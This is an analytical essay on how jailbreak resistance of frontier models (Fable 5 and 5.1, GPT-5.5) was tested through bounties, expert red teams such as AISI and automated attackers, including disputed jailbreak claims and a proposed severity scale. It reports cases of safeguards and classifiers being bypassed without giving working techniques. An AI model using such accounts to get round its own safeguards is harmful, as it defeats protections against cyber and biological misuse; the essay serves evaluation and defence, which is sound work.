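AISI's results do not show that the public bounty missed a universal jailbreak, because the bounty required a completed task and AISI had not reliably completed long tasks when Anthropic released the model. AISI's early success might have come close to a universal jailbreak by the standard of the classifier study, which asked for detailed answers to a set of questions. The bounty's stricter standard makes sense for hacking, where the greatest danger is a model that carries out a whole attack, but it makes "no universal jailbreak" a weaker claim here than it was for the weapons questions.

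AISI warned against comparing models by the hours it spent testing them. It had to adapt its methods to long tasks in a short testing window, and it was still modifying its attack at release. Its null result for complete tasks therefore comes from an unfinished search.

The private bounty is the weakest evidence of the eight, even though it was one of the few to test Fable 5 itself. Anthropic says the verification requirements and the short duration limited the number of attempts. The target was also so hard that Anthropic continued the programme as hourly paid work, partly to keep participants interested. This is consistent with people giving up on a prize they don't think they can win. The results of the paid work, if Anthropic publishes them, could show how much of the bounty's failure was due to lack of effort.

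Anthropic's automated attacker, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7, got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, both with default safeguards. These results are a kind of positive control, so the attacker's 5% against Fable 5 was not simply due to incompetence. The attacker could also return to an earlier point after a block, which human bounty participants could not. But Anthropic had trained Fable 5's classifiers on attacks from its internal automated red-teamers. If those red-teamers included this attacker or a similar one, the 5% would make the safeguards look more resistant to unfamiliar attacks than they are.

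Expert teams' results also varied widely. Of the five outside teams, only AISI and Trajectory Labs got substantial harmful help. If each team had an independent 40% chance of doing so, and a developer hired three of them, all three would fail 22% of the time. The 40% figure is very rough because the five teams had different targets, tasks and hours. Even so, the possibility of such failures is a reason to ask what an expert team did before giving its null result much weight.

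### What counted as a jailbreak

Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. Soon afterwards, Pliny the Liberator, a hacker known for jailbreaking AI models, posted screenshots and claimed to have got past its restrictions, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Pliny said the model had given useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation.

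Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. It said some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information already public. In its view, Pliny had persuaded the model to keep answering after it refused, but had not defeated the separate classifiers that guard against the worst risks.

Pliny and Anthropic used different standards. Pliny seems to have counted any method that gets the model to discuss topics it is supposed to avoid. Anthropic's spokesperson required a method that defeats the core safeguards and gives meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Both could be right by their own standards. Screenshots are weak evidence that the model's answers would help an attacker, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in concluding that they would not. An independent expert with the full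 conversations could have settled whether the answers would help, but not which standard to use.

The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials were responding to a report by Amazon researchers rather than to Pliny's claim. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

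Anthropic then gave other models the same work. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. This strongly suggests that the bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have. The tests do not show whether the bypass would have worked on harder vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 could find, which a cautious official would want to know.

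Anthropic's account does not give the government's standard for a jailbreak. The government's action suggests that it took a bypass seriously even without proof of unique danger, although officials may not have known at first that weaker models could do the same. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) calls the Amazon method a jailbreak technique, while Anthropic calls it a borderline case that exposed only routine defensive work.

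The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. That figure shows Anthropic fixed a known problem, but it is not evidence about techniques nobody had reported. Anthropic also says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

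By then, Anthropic was using the word "jailbreak" more broadly. *Redeploying Fable 5* counts any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards as a jailbreak and divides jailbreaks into three kinds. A minor jailbreak gets the model to do something probably harmless that the classifiers block as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considered all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far to be minor. This classification is clearer than arguing about whether they were jailbreaks, but someone still has to decide how severe each one is.

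### A scale for severity

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting a way to make that decision. Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions and add the scores to get a provisional level:

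| Question | What raises the score |
| --- | --- |
| How much capability does the attacker gain? | Help that goes well beyond existing tools and speeds up even experts |
| How broad is the gain? | One technique works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| How easy is it to turn into an attack? | The user needs little skill with AI models and few retries |
| How easy is it to obtain? | The technique is public, or so simple that it might as well be |

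If the attacker gains no capability, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Assessors may set the final level above the provisional one, for example if nobody can fix the problem soon, but not below it.

The same output can also score lower over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it before anyone else would have been dangerous, but one that finds it today scores zero because every scanner already detects it. By this standard, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is a relevant defence against the Amazon report, and Pliny's success in getting past the model's refusals would matter only if the answers gave attackers something new.

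The scale is useful for deciding what to fix first, but it can mislead as a measure of whether experts can break a system. A technique scores zero for ease of access if it took months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it secret. Most of AISI's findings would probably score zero under that rule. A universal jailbreak found by an expert team could therefore be rated below critical mainly because the team kept it secret. If someone else later found it independently and published it, the score would rise even though the safeguards had not changed.

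Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne where security researchers can report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anthropic didn't mention a reward in its announcement. Such a programme can collect findings from people who were not taking part in the bounties, such as the Amazon researchers.

### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic used the new scale to report results for its next model, Fable 5.1. The system card, dated 1 September 2026, says the company has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, and still has found none for Fable 5. It describes a critical jailbreak as one that is easy to find and use, and that works broadly on a model that could help an attacker a lot. The statement would be true even if experts had found a universal jailbreak that was hard to discover.

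The card's section on testing these safeguards includes neither a bounty nor a test by AISI. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same underlying model, so outsiders did not get the kind of expert result that had been most informative for Fable 5.

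Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours with more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic decided that one was permitted work. In the other ten, Anthropic's policy allows each piece of help the model gave when considered separately. Four of those ten led to a working exploit, and a less capable model supplied the critical steps each time.

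Whether those four count as jailbreaks again depends on the standard. Fable 5.1 never completed a forbidden task, but an attacker cares only about getting a working exploit. Anthropic expects less capable models to do about as well without Fable 5.1's help. It could test this by giving the same tasks to the weaker model alone, much as it reran the work in the Amazon report.

10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker trained partly on techniques from its public Arena, so the test partly substitutes for a bounty. It got no working exploits in 24 scenarios, and useful information for only two of 200 harmful or borderline questions. In tests with Anthropic's own automated attacker, Fable 5.1 was about as hard to break as Fable 5. These results are encouraging, but Fable 5 had also looked strong in similar tests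 while AISI was making progress against it.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the model's cyber and biology safeguards as strong, but no paired results from a bounty and an expert team appear to be public.

### GPT-5.5 and two different subjects

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also faced both a bounty and an expert team, but the two tested for different things. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak of the model's cyber safeguards in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, tasks in which the model acted as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but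 AISI could not check the final version because the one it received had a configuration problem. Its finding therefore applies to the earlier safeguards.

OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5 concerned biology, and the company has not published the outcome. Even if nobody won, AISI's success would not show that the bounty participants had missed a jailbreak, because the two searches differed in subject, standard of success, and probably access.

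Six hours of work on GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards is a poor guide to how long its biology safeguards would last, because the subject alone could make a very large difference. Davies reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) needed about five hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse, but only ten minutes for other harmful content. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart.

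OpenAI could compare the two directly by asking AISI to try the bounty's five questions in Codex Desktop, with the same rules and access as the participants. If nobody had won the bounty and AISI succeeded, the difference would probably be due to skill, tools or time. If AISI failed but then succeeded with its usual privileged access, the bounty's null result would still be useful evidence about ordinary attackers, though not about someone with inside knowledge of the safeguards.
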